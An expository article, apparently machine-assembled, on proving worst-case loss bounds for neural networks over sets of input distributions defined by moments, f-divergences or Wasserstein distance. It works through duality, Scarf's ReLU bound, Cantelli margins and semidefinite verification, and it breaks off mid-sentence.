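# Certifying neural networks over sets of input distributions defined by moments and divergences

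## What does it mean to certify a network over a set of distributions?

A neural network is a function with learned parameters that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Developers usually measure its quality on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that were not used in training. The share of these examples that the network gets wrong estimates its error rate under the probability distribution that produced the test set. Once deployed, the network often receives inputs from a different distribution. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving system that is trained on data from the northern hemisphere and might fail in a desert or in different weather. Distributional certification proves that the network's average loss stays below a limit under every distribution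 in a set.

Write $P$ for the reference distribution, usually the source of the test data, and $(X,Y)$ for a random input with its correct label. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each prediction. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ is the average penalty of the network $f$ when inputs and labels come from a distribution $Q$, with each outcome weighted by its probability under $Q$. The ambiguity set $U$ holds all the distributions that the guarantee must cover. To certify $f$ at level $\tau$ is to prove that

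$$\sup_{Q \in U} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] \le \tau .$$

The supremum is the smallest number that the expected loss does not exceed for any $Q$ in $U$. It is the maximum when some $Q$ in $U$ reaches it. The left-hand side is the worst-case risk, and any proven upper bound on it is a certificate.

An image classifier might mislabel 5% of the inputs from $P$. Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, its expected loss is its error rate, 0.05. The variance of the loss, meaning the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. In practice, these two numbers are estimated from a test set, but we treat them as exact for now. They don't limit the error rate under other distributions. For example, it is 100% under a distribution that produces only the mislabelled images. A certificate with $\tau = 0.10$ would prove that the error rate is at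 most 10% under every distribution in $U$. It would not prove that the deployment distribution is in $U$, and checking that requires data.

A method for computing certificates is sound if it never returns a false guarantee. Always returning "at most 100% error" is sound but useless, so tightness matters too. A certificate is tight if it equals the worst-case risk. Searching for bad distributions gives lower bounds on that risk. If someone finds a $Q$ in $U$ under which the classifier errs 12% of the time, the worst-case risk is at least 12%, and a sound method cannot return 10%. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, build searches of this kind, known as attacks, to compute lower bounds. A failed attack does not establish a guarantee, because the search may have missed a worse distribution.

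The choice of loss also matters. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the correct label even when the network predicts that label. Le and colleagues proved, for sets based on the Wasserstein distance (defined below), that worst-case risk ranks all classifiers in the same order as worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus an amount that depends on the label alone. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, and a classifier with worst-case error near 100% can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one whose worst-case error is zero. They also found pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, whose ranking under attack reversed between cross-entropy and zero-one loss. A certificate for cross-entropy still implies one for error. When a network makes a mistake, it gives the correct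 label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. A cross-entropy bound of $\tau$ therefore limits the error rate to $\tau/0.69$, but this limit can be very loose and is a poor basis for comparing two networks.

### Three families of ambiguity set

Most work describes $U$ by moments, an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey all three in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still treats them as the standard building blocks.

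A moment is the expectation of some chosen function of the input. The most common moment set fixes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table with the variance of each input coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, numbers for how each pair of coordinates varies together:

$$U = \{\,Q : \mathbb{E}_Q[X] = \mu,\ \mathrm{Cov}_Q[X] = \Sigma \,\}.$$

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) certifies networks over this set, partly because both moments are often available from data and partly to avoid assuming that inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The set constrains $X$ but not $Y$, so it suits requirements on the output itself, such as a safe range for a controller, or cases where the correct label is fixed.

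The moment set is also very wide. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the square root of the variance), Chebyshev's inequality allows at most 1/9 of the probability to lie three or more standard deviations from the mean. A distribution with probability 1/18 at $\mu - 3\sigma$, 1/18 at $\mu + 3\sigma$ and 8/9 at $\mu$ reaches this limit, so the bound is tight for the moment set. Kuhn and colleagues give the general form of this distribution. A Gaussian, by comparison, puts only about 0.3% of its probability that far out. Membership depends only on the moments, so a moment set admits inputs that the test data never contained, including implausible ones. More data sharpen the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but do not remove such distributions from the set.

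That drawback, on the account of Kuhn and colleagues, prompted the move to sets centred on a reference distribution, with a radius that the user can shrink. An f-divergence ball is one such set. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability densities of $P$ and $Q$ at a labelled input $z = (x,y)$. An f-divergence averages a function of their ratio:

$$D_\varphi(Q,P) = \int p(z)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right) dz, \qquad U = \{\,Q : D_\varphi(Q,P) \le r\,\}.$$

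Here $\varphi$ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function with $\varphi(1)=0$, so inputs that are equally common under both distributions add nothing. The function is traditionally written $f$, which gives $f$-divergences their name, but we use $\varphi$ because $f$ already stands for the network. Different choices of $\varphi$ give the four usual divergences. The third column below uses the 5% classifier and a distribution $Q$ that makes every mislabelled image twice as common and every other image 18/19 as common, which raises the error rate to 10%.

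| Divergence | $\varphi(s)$ | Distance from $P$ when errors double | Probability available for inputs that $P$ never produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | $s\ln s - s + 1$ | 0.021 | none |
| Chi-squared (Pearson) | $(s-1)^2$ | 0.053 | none |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert s-1\rvert$ | 0.050 | up to $r$ |
| Hellinger | $\tfrac12(\sqrt{s}-1)^2$, then the square root of the integral | 0.068 | up to $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$ for radius $\rho$ |

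A radius means little unless the divergence is specified. For example, a radius of 0.03 puts this $Q$ inside the Kullback-Leibler ball but outside the other three.

The last column depends on how much the divergence increases when $Q$ places probability where $p(z)$ is zero. Each unit of probability placed there adds the limit of $\varphi(s)/s$ as $s$ grows. For Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared that limit is infinite, so these balls contain only reweightings of what $P$ already produces. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives this limitation as a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls. For total variation and squared Hellinger the limit is one half, so these balls allow a limited amount of probability on new inputs. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the inputs to be anything, much like the contamination models of robust statistics,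 in which a fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. A Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 allows just under 2%. Reversing the arguments, so that the set is defined by $D(P,Q) \le r$ instead of $D(Q,P) \le r$, admits new inputs even for Kullback-Leibler.

What a certificate covers also depends on whether $P$ is the test set or the distribution it was drawn from. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite test set contains only reweightings of that test set. The Hellinger distance has a similar limitation because, as Weber and colleagues note, any continuous distribution lies at the maximum distance of 1 from a finite sample. They instead centre their ball on the underlying distribution and add a statistical allowance for having only a sample from it.

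A Wasserstein ball takes account of how far apart inputs are. Kuhn and colleagues use the picture of two piles of sand: a transport plan $\gamma$ lists how much sand to carry from each place in the pile $P$ to each place in the pile $Q$, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. With $d$ the distance between two points and $p \ge 1$ the order,

$$W_p(Q,P) = \inf_{\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\right)^{1/p}, \qquad U = \{\,Q : W_p(Q,P)\le r\,\}.$$

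The infimum is the largest number that no plan's cost falls below. For order 1, the radius limits the average distance moved. With $r = 0.1$, every input may move by 0.1, or a tenth of the inputs by 1, or a hundredth by 10. Order 2 gives long moves more weight, so the same radius lets only a hundredth of the inputs move by 1. In the limit $p=\infty$, no input may move further than 0.1. At radius zero, the ball contains only $P$. For a bounded input space, *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a ball with a large enough radius contains every distribution that puts all its probability on one point.

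Wasserstein balls can thus include distributions with new inputs, provided those inputs lie near old ones. If every photograph is brightened slightly, it may be that none of the resulting images ever occurred under $P$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance stays small. If the images are unchanged but night scenes become twice as common, the divergences can be modest, but the Wasserstein distance may be large because probability has to move a long way, from daytime images to night ones. In the Wasserstein ball used by Le and colleagues, changing a label has infinite transport cost, so each class keeps its share of the data, whereas a divergence ball lets those shares change.

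### One input, one distribution, or many

Most research on neural network verification concerns single inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines a network as robust at an input $x$ with label $y$ if $y$ keeps the highest score at every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers either require heavy computation or compute only bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) expresses the check in terms of a margin, the most by which a wrong label's score can exceed that of $y$ within the region. Incomplete verifiers, which are sound but not tight, compute an upper bound on that margin. If the bound is negative, the input is certifiably robust. If it is zero or more, the result is inconclusive, since the true margin may still be negative. Repeating the check over a dataset gives the share of inputs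 with a proof of robustness.

This pointwise verification is a special case of the distributional problem. Write $\delta_{x'}$ for the point mass at $x'$, the distribution that produces $x'$ every time, and let

$$U = \{\,\delta_{x'} : \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

with the label fixed at $y$. The expected loss under $\delta_{x'}$ is just the loss at $x'$, so the worst-case risk is the largest loss anywhere in the region. Under the zero-one loss it is either 0 or 1, and any certificate below 1 proves that the region contains no mistake. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, state verification for an arbitrary set of input distributions and recover robust classification in exactly this way. Their framework also covers cases in between, such as one unfamiliar image plus random noise, where the noise may follow any distribution in a given class and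 the network's average confidence in every label must stay low.

Adding every other distribution on the same region to $U$ does not change the worst-case risk, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. If a set restricts only where inputs may lie, its worst-case risk is therefore the risk at the single worst input. For the 5% classifier, if the region contains all images, one mislabelled image is enough to make the worst-case risk 1. Moment conditions and radii limit how often bad inputs can occur, so they allow a certificate of, say, 10% for a network that makes some mistakes.

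Verification under a known input distribution is the other extreme, where the ambiguity set has one member and even an exact result covers only that distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) carries the Fourier transform of a given input distribution through the network layer by layer and computes the probability that the output falls in a safe set. The network passes if that probability is at least $1-p$, for instance 95%. The method can handle Cauchy inputs, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean or variance and so fit in no mean-and-covariance set. But it multiplies the transforms of individual neurons, which is exact only if the neurons are independent, and neurons that share inputs generally are not. In one trial, the result differed from a simulation with 10,000 samples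 by a reported 0.049. Such an approximation may be good enough for many purposes, but without a proven bound on its error it is not sound.

### Evaluation, training and two confusing names

Much of the theory behind ambiguity sets comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a decision that performs best under the worst distribution in $U$. For a network with parameters $\theta$, that means solving

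$$\inf_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)].$$

Certification keeps $\theta$ fixed and bounds the inner supremum, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem. A robustly trained network has no guarantee until someone bounds its worst-case risk, because training may have used an approximate worst case. A network can also receive a certificate even if its developers never considered distribution shift. Weber and colleagues treat the network as a black box with a bounded loss, and Berrada and colleagues focus on networks that were trained without any provision for verification.

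Two terms in this literature are easy to misread. Weber and colleagues call their bound "pointwise" because it applies to one particular model rather than uniformly to a whole class of models, not because it applies to a single input. Some papers on "Wasserstein robustness" treat one image as a distribution of brightness over pixels. Their Wasserstein ball contains altered versions of that image, so a proof over the ball is a guarantee around a single input, with an unusual notion of distance. It does not bound the error rate when the population of images changes.

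## How does an infinite set of distributions reduce to a finite calculation?

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can find the worst-case risk by trying them in turn. The way round this is easiest to see for moment sets. Write $\ell(x)$ for the network's loss at input $x$, with the correct label fixed, and suppose that we know the expectations $c_1,\dots,c_n$ of $n$ functions $g_1,\dots,g_n$ of the input. The worst-case risk is the value of

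$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[g_i(X)] = c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,n.$$

Mathematicians call this the generalised moment problem. If the input is a single number with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $n=2$, the functions are $x$ and $x^2$, and their expectations are $m$ and $m^2+s^2$. Failure probabilities fit the same form if $\ell$ is 1 at the inputs where the network fails and 0 elsewhere.

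The unknown is a distribution, and doubling the probability of an input doubles its contribution to every expectation. The problem is therefore a linear programme, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. It has one unknown weight for each possible input but only $n+1$ constraints, including the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Because there are so few constraints, we can restrict the search to distributions on a few points, or instead solve a dual problem with only $n+1$ unknowns.

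### A few points are enough

Suppose that $Q$ puts probability 1/4 on each of the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, and that the network fails at inputs of 3 or more. The mean is 0, the average square is 5, and the failure probability is 25%. Moving probability 1/12 from −3 to 3 and 1/4 from 1 to −1 changes the weights to 1/6, 1/2, 0 and 1/3. Both moments stay the same, the failure probability rises to 33%, and only three of the four points still have positive probability.

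This step works whenever a distribution has more than $n+1$ points. A change to the weights preserves the total and the moments if it satisfies $n+1$ linear equations, and with more weights than equations, a nonzero solution always exists. Either that change or its reverse keeps the expected loss at least as high as before, and we can continue in that direction until some weight reaches zero. Repeating the step leaves at most $n+1$ points. The Chebyshev example in the previous section has two moment conditions and places probability on exactly three points, $\mu-3\sigma$, $\mu$ and $\mu+3\sigma$.

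A continuous distribution has no finite list of weights to adjust, so it needs one more argument. By the Richter–Tchakaloff theorem, there is a distribution on finitely many points with the same moments and the same expected loss. *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem* (2026) notes that this theorem needs no further assumptions. Another proof approach searches only the extreme points of the set, the distributions that are not mixtures of others in it, but the same paper gives examples of sets with no extreme points. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) credits the finite reduction to Rogosinski, while *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) calls it the Richter–Rogosinski theorem.

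Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, made the reduction the basis of a general method for certifying engineering systems. A system is certified if its response can be shown to exceed a safety threshold with probability at most $\epsilon$, given only what the engineers know. Their simplest example is a seesaw that runs from 0 to 1 and must balance at $m$. You have a pound of modelling clay and want to put as much of it as possible at or beyond a point $a$ to the right of $m$. The best plan is to put that clay exactly at $a$, where it has the least leverage, and the rest at 0. The share at $a$ is then $m/a$, the bound given by Markov's inequality. If a classifier gives the wrong labels a total probability of 0.05 on average, that total can therefore reach 0.5 on at most 10% of inputs.

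The theorem of Owhadi and colleagues also covers independent inputs. They apply it to a steel ball striking a steel plate, where failure means the ball does not perforate the plate. Plate thickness, impact angle and speed vary independently, and the mean area of the hole lies between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². This range counts as one moment condition, so each of the three inputs needs at most two values. The search over all distributions becomes a search over nine numbers: two values and one probability for each input. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) uses a similar reduction where moments are known separately on parts of each input's range. The paper notes that dependent inputs require a joint distribution instead of a product, and the pixels of an image are clearly dependent.

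A finite search can still be very large. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 coordinates, and fixing their means and covariances takes 308,504 conditions. By the theorem, the search then covers distributions on up to 308,505 images, each with its own weight. We would have to choose every pixel of these images to maximise the network's average loss, a problem that generally has many local optima. A suboptimal solution gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, as an attack does.

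### A function above the loss

A certificate has to cover every distribution at once. Choose numbers $\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ and form the function

$$h(x)=\lambda_0+\lambda_1 g_1(x)+\dots+\lambda_n g_n(x).$$

If $h(x)\ge\ell(x)$ at every possible input, then for every $Q$ in the moment set

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]\ =\ \lambda_0+\lambda_1c_1+\dots+\lambda_nc_n .$$

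The inequality holds because raising a quantity everywhere cannot lower its average. The equality holds because $h$ contains only functions whose expectations we know. The right-hand side no longer depends on $Q$, so it is a certificate. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$'s that make it as small as possible.

If $c_i$ rises by one unit, the bound changes by $\lambda_i$. Any choice of $\lambda$'s that keeps $h$ at or above the loss gives a sound bound, even if another choice would give a tighter one. In the seesaw example, the failure function is 0 below $a$ and 1 from $a$ upwards, and the line $y/a$ lies at or above it. The line's expectation is $m/a$, the same value we reached with the clay.

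When the two values agree, the bound is tight. *Tight Bounds for a Class of Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Risk Measures* (2020) traces the general result to a 1962 paper by Isii. Kuhn and colleagues give conditions under which the best dual bound equals the worst-case risk. If the mean and covariance are known and the loss is non-negative, the two are equal whenever the inputs vary at least a little in every direction. Even then, there may be no single distribution that attains the worst-case risk. For example, if an input has mean 0 and variance 1, the probability that it is at least 0 can be as close to 1 as we like but can't equal 1, because an input that has mean 0 and is never negative must always be 0, which would give it no variance.

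If a worst distribution exists and the bound is tight, all of its probability lies where $h$ equals the loss. Otherwise $h$ would have a larger expectation than the loss, and the bound would not be tight. This often makes it possible to guess the worst distribution from the proof, or vice versa.

The method fails if the moments carry too little information. A ReLU neuron, the most common unit in modern networks, outputs $\max(x,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we know only the mean of $x$, then $h$ must be a straight line. No line stays above zero on the left and above $x$ on the right, and the neuron's expected output can be arbitrarily large. If we also know the variance, $h$ can be a parabola, which can stay above both. The divergence and Wasserstein balls of the previous section have duals that follow the same principle, and the Wasserstein dual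 penalizes the distance that probability mass moves.

### One ReLU neuron in full

Let a neuron's input have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and write $t=\sqrt{m^2+s^2}$. The largest possible expected output is

$$\sup_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\max(X,0)] = \tfrac12\,(m+t).$$

Herbert Scarf found this formula in 1958 while studying how much stock a retailer should order when it knows only the mean and variance of demand. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates it for the expected amount by which demand exceeds an order quantity $q$. Setting $q=0$ and allowing demand to be negative gives the formula for the neuron.

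The proof uses the parabola

$$h(x)=\frac{(x+t)^2}{4t}.$$

It is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative. It also lies above the line $x$, because $h(x)-x=(x-t)^2/(4t)$, which is again never negative. Hence $h(x)\ge\max(x,0)$ everywhere. Since the average of $x^2$ is $m^2+s^2=t^2$, the expectation of $h$ is

$$\frac{t^2+2tm+t^2}{4t}=\tfrac12\,(m+t).$$

The parabola touches the neuron's output only at $-t$ and $t$, so the worst-case distribution must put all its probability on these two points. To have mean $m$, it must put probability $\tfrac12(1+m/t)$ on $t$ and the rest on $-t$. Its average square is $t^2$, as required, and its expected output is $t\cdot\tfrac12(1+m/t)$, which equals the bound. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) states that Scarf's worst case is unique.

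For $m=-1$ and $s=1$, $t=\sqrt2\approx1.414$ and the bound is 0.207. The worst input equals 1.414 with probability 14.6% and −1.414 otherwise. A Gaussian input with the same mean and standard deviation gives an expected output of 0.083. The table repeats the comparison for other means, with $s=1$.

| Mean input $m$ | Worst-case expected output | Expected output, Gaussian input | Probability of the upper point in the worst case |
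|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.081 | 0.0004 | 2.6% |
| −2 | 0.118 | 0.008 | 5.3% |
| −1 | 0.207 | 0.083 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.207 | 1.083 | 85.4% |

The two columns are close for a neuron that is usually active. For one that is usually off, the worst case depends on a rare large input that a Gaussian almost never produces. At $m=-3$, the bound is more than 200 times the Gaussian value. *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* (2026) studies a version of Scarf's problem that averages only the outcomes between two chosen quantiles. The worst-case distributions still have two points, but the worst-case value falls to zero when the threshold is high enough, because the average leaves out the extreme outcomes.

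The parabola can be reused when the moments change. For $m=-1$ and $s=1$ it is $0.354+0.5x+0.177x^2$. If the variance turns out to be 1.5 instead of 1, the average of $x^2$ rises by 0.5, and the same coefficients give a bound of 0.296. This bound is still valid and only slightly looser than the 0.291 that the formula gives for the new variance.

A neuron in a real network receives many inputs, multiplies them by weights $w$, and adds the results to a constant $b$. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the sum has mean $w^\top\mu+b$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Kuhn and colleagues prove that every distribution with this mean and variance can arise from some distribution of the inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Scarf's formula therefore remains tight for a neuron with any number of inputs. For example, two uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation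 1, weights 0.6 and 0.8, and a constant of −1 give a sum with mean −1 and variance 1, as in the neuron worked out above.

Knowing more about the input can lower the bound. Inputs to later layers are often outputs of ReLU neurons, so they cannot be negative. For a neuron that computes $\max(x-0.5,0)$ on an input with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, Scarf's formula gives a bound of 0.809, but the worst distribution includes a negative input. Excluding negative inputs lowers the bound to 0.75, which is attained when the input is 0 or 2 with equal probability.

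### Failure probabilities need enormous margins

Often the requirement is a limit on how frequently something happens, such as a controller's output leaving its safe range. Suppose that the output has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the limit lies $k$ standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality states that

$$Q(X\ge m+ks)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The proof again uses a parabola. In terms of $z=(x-m)/s$, the function $h(z)=(kz+1)^2/(1+k^2)^2$ is never negative, equals 1 at $z=k$ and rises from there. It therefore lies on or above the failure function, so its expectation, $1/(1+k^2)$, is an upper bound on the failure probability. The two functions touch at $z=k$ and $z=-1/k$, and a distribution on these two points reaches the bound. In the four-point example, the limit of 3 was $3/\sqrt5$ standard deviations above the mean, so the largest possible failure probability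 is 5/14, or 36%. This is slightly more than the 33% we reached by changing the weights without moving the points.

Certifying a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$ requires a margin of at least $k=\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$. Owhadi and colleagues list limits used in practice, including 5% for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mining and one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic event in aviation.

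| Permitted failure probability | Margin from mean and variance alone | Margin for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.1 |
| One in a billion | 31,623 | 6.0 |

(Margins are in standard deviations.) At 0.1%, the two columns differ by a factor of ten, and a better proof would not narrow the gap. Suppose an output is 0.03 standard deviations below its mean 99.9% of the time and 31.6 standard deviations above it the remaining 0.1%. It has the required mean and variance, and it reaches a limit 31.6 standard deviations above the mean exactly 0.1% of the time. If the limit were any closer, some distribution in the set would violate the 0.1% requirement. The margin can be reduced only by knowing or assuming enough to exclude such distributions.

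Assuming a more realistic shape may help less than one would expect. If the distribution has a single peak, the bound on the probability of being at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, falls from Chebyshev's $1/k^2$ to $4/(9k^2)$ for large $k$. A 0.1% guarantee then needs 21 standard deviations instead of 31.6. Knowing the fourth moment helps more. If the average of $z^4$ is 3, as it is for a Gaussian, the function $z^4/k^4$ gives a bound of $3/k^4$, and the same guarantee needs only 7.4 standard deviations. However, the fourth moment is hard to estimate from data because rare large values dominate it.

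The same margins limit how severe the bad outcomes are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\epsilon$ is the average of the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case CVaR over all distributions with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ is $m+s\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$. If the limit is 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, the average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes stays within it.

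### Where the network enters

So far the loss has been a function that we could draw. For a whole network with known input mean and covariance, the dual function is a quadratic in all the inputs, and the certificate needs

$$\lambda_0+\lambda^\top x+x^\top\Lambda x\ \ge\ \ell(x)\quad\text{for every possible input }x,$$

where the vector $\lambda$ and the matrix $\Lambda$ hold the prices. No distribution appears in this condition. It is a claim about the network at each single input, so checking it is pointwise verification. Two things are different from the usual check around one image. The region is the entire input space, or whatever part of it the inputs can occupy, and the ceiling on the loss varies from input to input.

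Testing the condition on a sample of inputs is not enough. For the earlier neuron with $m=-1$ and $s=1$, the parabola $0.30+0.5x+0.177x^2$ is slightly lower than the correct one, yet it passes at $x=-2$, $0$ and $2$. It would give a bound of 0.154, which is false because the worst distribution reaches 0.207. The parabola is too low near $x=\pm1.414$, by about 0.054. A verifier that finds this shortfall can repair the proof by adding 0.054 to the constant, which brings the bound back to 0.207. If an incomplete verifier could prove only that the shortfall is at most 0.08, adding 0.08 would give a bound of 0.234, which is sound but not tight. Any looseness in the pointwise verifier therefore carries over to the distributional certificate.

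For some losses, the infinitely many conditions become a few that a computer can check exactly. Kuhn and colleagues treat a loss that is the largest of $J$ quadratic functions, with inputs in an ellipsoid or in the whole space. They replace the condition with $J$ matrix inequalities, each requiring that a matrix built from the prices have no negative eigenvalues. The resulting problem is a semidefinite programme, for which reliable algorithms exist. A ReLU neuron is the larger of the two functions $0$ and $x$, so it needs two such inequalities:

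$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_2&\tfrac12\lambda_1\\ \tfrac12\lambda_1&\lambda_0\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\lambda_2&\tfrac12(\lambda_1-1)\\ \tfrac12(\lambda_1-1)&\lambda_0\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

Scarf's parabola has $\lambda_0=t/4$, $\lambda_1=1/2$ and $\lambda_2=1/(4t)$. Both determinants are then exactly zero, because the parabola touches both pieces of the neuron.

A network of such neurons rarely has this form. Even when two neurons share a single input, different distributions can produce their worst cases. If the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron $\max(x,0)$ has a worst-case expected output of 0.5, and $\max(x-1,0)$ has one of 0.207. The expected sum of the two outputs is therefore at most 0.707, but no distribution reaches this bound, because the first worst case occurs only when the inputs are −1 and 1, and the second only when they are −0.41 and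 2.41.

Further layers add and subtract these outputs, so the network's loss is generally no longer the largest of a few simple functions. The network is linear within each pattern of active and inactive neurons, so we could treat each pattern separately, but 100 ReLU neurons can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$. Moment problems can also be hard to solve even without a network. Kishida avoids listing the patterns by using quadratic inequalities that the input and output of each neuron always satisfy. A single matrix inequality then covers the whole network, but it is only a sufficient condition, so a safe network can fail it.

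## What can be certified from the mean and covariance of the inputs?

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) presented an early method for this problem in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*. They find a bounded region that contains the input with high probability, then try to prove that the network maps the entire region to safe outputs.

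The region is an ellipsoid. For an input with $n$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, let

$$D(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

For an input $x \in \mathbb{R}^n$, let $D(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the inputs. This is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. Its average is exactly $n$ under every distribution with this mean and covariance. By Markov's inequality, $D(X)$ exceeds $n/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$. The ellipsoid $D(x)\le n/(1-p)$ therefore contains the input with probability at least $p$. If the network's output is safe for every point in the ellipsoid, then the output is safe with probability at least $p$ under all of these distributions.

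With two inputs and $p=0.95$, the ellipsoid extends 6.3 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.4 for a Gaussian. With 64 inputs, the distances are 35.8 and 9.1.

### Neurons as quadratic inequalities

The harder part is to prove something about every point in the ellipsoid without listing the activation patterns. Write $z$ for the input of a ReLU neuron and $y$ for its output. Then $y=\max(z,0)$ exactly when

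$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y^2=zy.$$

The equation forces $y$ to be either 0 or $z$, and the inequalities pick the larger one. Any two neurons $i$ and $j$ also satisfy

$$(y_j-y_i)^2\le(y_j-y_i)(z_j-z_i),$$

because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and never rises faster than its input.

Now collect the network's input, the outputs of all its neurons and the number 1 in one long vector $v$. Each neuron's input is a linear function of $v$, so all these conditions are quadratic in $v$. Multiply each inequality by a non-negative price, multiply each equation by a price of either sign, and add them up. The result is a matrix $M_{\rm mid}$ with $v^\top M_{\rm mid}v\ge0$ whenever $v$ comes from a real run of the network. A second matrix, $M_{\rm in}$, gives $v^\top M_{\rm in}v\ge0$ for inputs in the ellipsoid. A third, $M_{\rm out}$, describes the safety requirement, which holds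 when $v^\top M_{\rm out}v\le0$. The network is safe on the whole ellipsoid if some choice of prices gives

$$M_{\rm in}+M_{\rm mid}+M_{\rm out}\preceq0,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. For any $v$, the three quadratic terms then add up to at most zero. The first two are non-negative, so the third cannot be positive.

Control engineers call this argument the S-procedure. Finding the multipliers is a semidefinite programme, as it was for the single neuron in the previous section. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas used a convex variant to find the smallest output ellipsoid they could certify with their inequality. They tested it on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. The inputs came from a Gaussian rather than from the wider moment set.

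*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), by the same researchers, measures how loose the bounds are. It bounds the largest output of random networks with ten inputs, each of which could move by 0.2. For one hidden layer, the average bound from semidefinite programming was 1.12 and the true maximum was 1.07. For two layers, they were 2.52 and 2.04, so the gap grew from 5% to 24%. Linear programming, which needs less computation, gave bounds of 1.81 for one layer and 7.62 for two. The paper reports no exact values for deeper networks. At five layers, the semidefinite programme took 165 seconds and gave a bound of 219, compared with 3,005 from the linear programme.

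### From how often to how badly

A confidence ellipsoid limits how often the output is unsafe but not how far it can stray. A controller that leaves its safe range 5% of the time might overshoot by a hair or by enough to wreck the machine. The CVaR from the previous section, which averages the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes, accounts for both. For a loss $L$ and a distribution $Q$, the formal definition is

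$$\mathrm{CVaR}^Q_\varepsilon[L]=\inf_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\tfrac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max(L-\beta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\beta$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it. Suppose that $L$ is positive when the output is unsafe. If the CVaR of $L$ is at most zero, the output is unsafe with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If that probability were higher, $L$ would be positive on all of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes, so its average over them, which is the CVaR, would also be positive.

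The worst-case CVaR is the supremum over the moment set $U$:

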